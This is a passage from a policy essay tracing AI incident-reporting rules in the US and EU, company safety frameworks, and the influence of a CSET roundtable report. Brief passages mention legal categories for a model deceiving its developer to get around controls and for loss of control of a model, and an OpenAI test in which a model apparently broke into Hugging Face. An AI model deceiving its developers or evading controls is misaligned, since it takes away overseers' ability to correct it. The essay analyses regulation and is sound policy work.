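Part of this reporting system already existed when O'Brien and colleagues wrote in June 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about their training of powerful models, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on genetic sequences.

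The order came closer than any later American law to what CSET had proposed, because it covered a model's capabilities and applied before any accident occurred. But Kolt and colleagues noted that it did not specify exactly what the reports should contain. O'Brien and colleagues found that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security received the compulsory reports, but that no agency served as a general clearinghouse and there was no clear place to send voluntary reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 2026 arrangement for early government access to models covers only hacking, so nothing as broad has replaced the order at the federal level.

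The California Legislature followed with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to such incidents. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks (CalMatters, 2025), which fills a gap that O'Brien and colleagues had identified. Developers and members of the public can submit reports through a portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

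New York followed with the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An amendment had cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

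The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which commits them to giving their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The table gives the Act's terms as adopted in 2024.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
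| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties have applied since August 2025 |

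The two state laws define a critical safety incident in the same narrow way. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only single events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

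The discovery in O'Brien and colleagues' story would not qualify, since nothing has happened yet. The break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify either. On the published facts, it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. Whether it fits the deception category is arguable, because OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI, but the company would have had a reasonable case for not reporting it.

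The authorities can still learn of a dangerous capability, though more slowly, through developers' risk assessments. Both states require large developers to submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries cover some of what Toner wanted quarterly tests to cover, but they rely on the company's own assessment. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

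The California and New York laws both exempt the reports from public-records requests, but neither offers the reduced liability that CSET suggested. Officials may pass the reports to other parts of government, but the laws do not provide for sending them to other developers, who will get only anonymised annual summaries. California's first summary is due in 2027 and New York's in 2028, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much companies are reporting.

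The fines are small. For a company just above the revenue threshold for a large developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but neither law fines them for failing to do so. New York's law does more to address the shortage of public expertise, because it creates a dedicated office and charges large developers for the office's costs. Both laws also face federal opposition. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House order to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

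### What the companies promise

Because the laws require so little reporting of capabilities, much depends on the companies' own safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. The scores measure only what companies put in writing, and a company may do more or less than that in practice.

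Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks leave important decisions to the company's discretion, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Promises to inform governments also differ in how much discretion they leave. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it "will notify" a relevant US government body if a model needs more than the company's second level of protection. Google DeepMind, which co-hosted the roundtable, said it "aims to share information" with appropriate authorities, but only if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed an unmitigated material risk. Under that wording, Google DeepMind would have no reason to tell anyone about the capability if it judged its own safeguards sufficient.

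California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their commitments but also to make them vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had already weakened some commitments in later versions of their frameworks without clearly explaining why.

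## Who used the report, and how much influence can be shown

The executive order, the two state laws and the companies' safety frameworks each contain something the roundtable wanted, but this is weak evidence that the roundtable influenced them. Many people were asking for tests and reports in 2023, and legislators can write a law that resembles a report without having read it. Better evidence would be a document that uses the report, or an idea that appeared in the report first and in a law or policy later.

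### The known uses

The report has few known uses, and nearly all are by people with some connection to it. PNNL published its article on 2 November 2023 about a discussion that its own chief scientist for AI had joined. Research organisations routinely publish such articles, and this one is not evidence that any government body changed its plans.

Google DeepMind made fuller use of the report. The safety chapter of its summary, *Opportunities & Risks*, takes a definition of tool use from the report, quotes it several times and refers readers to it for a detailed account of safety risks. However, Google DeepMind co-hosted the event behind the report, and the summary is a draft.

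The main scholarly use of the report is by Kolt and colleagues, who cite it once, in their introduction, as a source on the risks of frontier AI. In the next sentence they describe a growing consensus in favour of reporting safety information to government and industry. They support this with four other works, one of them by Thomas Woodside of CSET, who is also one of their paper's ten authors. For their liability safe harbour they cite a 2024 paper and a comment that a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study sent to the US government in June 2023. They make more use of another Toner publication than of this report, quoting a 2021 CSET paper on AI accidents to sum up the case for reporting. Their reporting scheme is close to what the roundtable wanted, but they do not credit the roundtable with it.

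Kolt and colleagues could easily have known about the report. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, including Mikel Rodriguez, who had attended the roundtable, and the group already thanked Lucy Lim for comments in the first version of their paper, from April 2024. Ideas may well have passed from one project to the other in conversation. Google DeepMind writes in *What We Learned* that people who met at its roundtables went on to pursue ideas together, but it doesn't name them.

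Muffett, who mocked the list of dangerous capabilities on his blog, is the only known user of the report without an obvious tie to its hosts or participants.

The report may have had more influence than this. Officials often take an idea from a briefing without citing it, and any traces of a report written for policymakers are most likely to be in government papers and testimony. CSET is well placed to reach policymakers. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Toner for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described CSET as "one of the most, possibly the most, influential think tanks" in its field, but a think tank's reputation is weak evidence of any one report's influence.

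### Which ideas came first

The report's main proposals were circulating before CSET published it, and at least one was circulating before the roundtable met. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, published on 16 June 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that leading AI companies share information with the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence to help it anticipate emerging risks and opportunities. Jess Whittlestone joined the roundtable the following month.

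Whittlestone was also one of six lead authors on *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023. In it, Anderljung and colleagues call for risk assessments before a model's release, scrutiny by outside experts, and monitoring afterwards. They name three building blocks of regulation: setting standards, giving regulators visibility through registration and reporting, and ensuring that developers comply. CSET sorts its policy levers into nearly the same three categories: visibility and understanding, best practices, and incentives and enforcement.

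Anderljung and colleagues revised their paper in November 2023, so the roundtable report could have influenced a few details. It can't have influenced the basic ideas, because the companies that went to the White House that July had already promised to allow outside testing and share information with governments.

The report's wording most closely resembles that of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's response to a government white paper. Whittlestone worked at the Centre. The response has a section called "Incentivising and Enforcing Best Practices", and the CSET report uses the phrases "defining best practices" and "incentivizing and enforcing certain behaviors". Both documents recommend a voluntary pilot in which AI companies share information. The response is undated, so either text could have come first. If the resemblance is more than chance, the simplest explanation is that Whittlestone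 brought the scheme to the roundtable or picked it up there.

President Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023, the same month CSET published the report. Officials had at most a few weeks to read it and revise the order, so the published text can hardly have shaped the order. A participant could have passed on the conclusions over the summer, but there is no known evidence that anyone did.

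The content of the laws does not suggest much influence either. The order and both state laws apply to models based on the amount of computation used to train them, a criterion that CSET's summaries of the roundtable don't mention. The state laws also leave out reduced liability, one of the roundtable's less common proposals. Others had already proposed most of what the laws share with the report.

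In June 2024, O'Brien and colleagues published a plan for disclosing dangerous capabilities that has much in common with what the roundtable wanted. Their 14-page bibliography does not include the roundtable report, although they clearly knew people close to it. They thank Chris Painter, who took part in the roundtable, as well as Kolt and Woodside, and they list a different CSET paper that Toner co-wrote in 2023. They based their list of what developers should report on two proposals, one by Kolt and colleagues and the other by Mulani and Whittlestone. One can therefore trace these ideas from June 2023 to June 2024 without relying on the roundtable report, although roundtable participants appear at every stage.

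A small group of specialists probably worked out the ideas together. *Responsible Reporting* shares four of its ten authors with the earlier *Frontier AI Regulation*, and in the revised version of that earlier paper Anderljung and colleagues thank Toner and Lim for their comments. Citations record only part of what people exchange when they read one another's drafts. The roundtable report gave officials a useful account of what much of this group already believed, so little can be traced to the report alone.

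### Two other CSET publications

Toner co-wrote two other CSET publications that came out in October 2023, and it is easy to confuse them with the roundtable report.

The blog post *Regulating the AI Frontier*, by Toner and Fist, came out of separate workshops that CSET held with the Center for a New American Security, where Timothy Fist was a fellow. The workshops had a narrower purpose than the roundtable, which was to work out how a law should define frontier AI and what it should require of developers. Toner and Fist would define frontier models as those at or beyond the current cutting edge, rather than by a fixed level of risk, which would eventually cover models far behind the best.

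They thought the amount of computation used in training could help identify such models, since it is fairly easy to measure, but they expected companies to find creative ways of counting it. They compared this with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many customers to split large payments into smaller ones.

Toner and Fist were more cautious than the roundtable about compulsory testing. They thought it was too early to write tests into law, because nobody had agreed on which tests to run. They would start with a register of large models and have developers report whatever assessments they were already doing, then turn these into requirements later. Meanwhile, government would build its own expertise so companies weren't "grading their own homework".

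Biden's order took a similar approach to reporting that same month. It resembles the blog post more than it does the roundtable report, but the timing makes it about as unlikely that the post influenced the order.

Neither of CSET's summaries of the roundtable includes Toner and Fist's warning about regulatory capture, that rules could serve powerful incumbents. The omission is curious because Google DeepMind, one such incumbent, co-hosted the discussion.

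*Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner, is about costly signals, meaning actions that make a promise more believable because someone who did not mean it would lose by taking them. News coverage linked it to the November 2023 dispute on OpenAI's board, and it is the CSET paper that O'Brien and colleagues list. Someone who remembers a controversial Toner paper from that autumn is probably thinking of this one, and its notoriety should not count towards the influence of the roundtable report.

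### Writing with a developer

The author's note to Toner and Fist's post discloses that Toner held an unpaid seat on OpenAI's board. The lack of pay removes the most obvious financial motive, but a director still has duties to the organisation.

Working with a developer gave CSET knowledge it would have struggled to get otherwise, such as Botvinick's five extensions of the language model. Without the companies, the meeting would have lacked the expertise that CSET thought governments were missing.

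The drawback is that readers can't easily tell whose views they are reading. Google DeepMind's draft describes the five extensions as ones "we proposed", and a footnote in *Opportunities & Risks* credits Botvinick's presentation. CSET's executive summary presents the same five as a plain statement about where AI is going, with no mention of the company that supplied them. The draft then quotes the CSET report on the dangers of tool use, one of the five. By that point, a company's account of its own industry has the authority of a university think tank. The account was accurate, but someone who read only the summary in 2023 could not have known that it needed checking.

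The company may also have influenced the conversations before they began. In *What We Learned*, which looks back on the whole series, Google DeepMind says the reading sent out in advance influenced how participants framed the conversations. It compiled that reading with its partner organisations, and it says they designed the agendas to keep any single perspective from dominating. CSET therefore helped shape the framing too, though how the two divided the work is unclear.

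Anonymity makes the problem worse. CSET attributes the remark that industry has too much responsibility only to "several participants", and its summary gives no names or affiliations, so readers can't tell whether Google DeepMind's staff were among them. If they were, the remark deserves extra weight, because they would have been inviting more oversight of their own employer. Otherwise, it is a familiar complaint from outside.

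It is also hard to tell who endorses the proposals. CSET's short summary labels them "Recommendation 1" and "Recommendation 2", but its disclaimer covers them too. Google DeepMind could therefore co-host the roundtable without promising to follow its call for developers to tell the authorities about dangerous capabilities. Under its later safety framework, the company only "aims to share information" in certain cases, which is a weaker commitment than the roundtable asked for.

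The evidence is mixed on whether a developer's involvement produces weak proposals. Reduced liability and industry certification plainly suit developers, though there is a public case for both. But *Frontier AI Regulation*, which has 24 authors, eight of them affiliated with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm, discusses licences for frontier models and penalties for breaking the rules. Those ideas go further than anything in CSET's summaries of the roundtable. Strict rules can also suit a large company if its smaller rivals can't afford to comply, so the strictness of a proposal is a poor test of its authors' independence.

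Toner and Fist gave company staff a smaller role. Microsoft and OpenAI employees were technical contributors to their workshops, but Toner and Fist presented the conclusions as theirs alone. This arrangement is better because the developers supply facts and somebody else decides what follows from them. Even so, Toner was an OpenAI director, and Fist had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, one of the proposals the post assessed. In 2023 it was hard to find people who knew frontier AI well and had no stake in the companies or the proposals under discussion.
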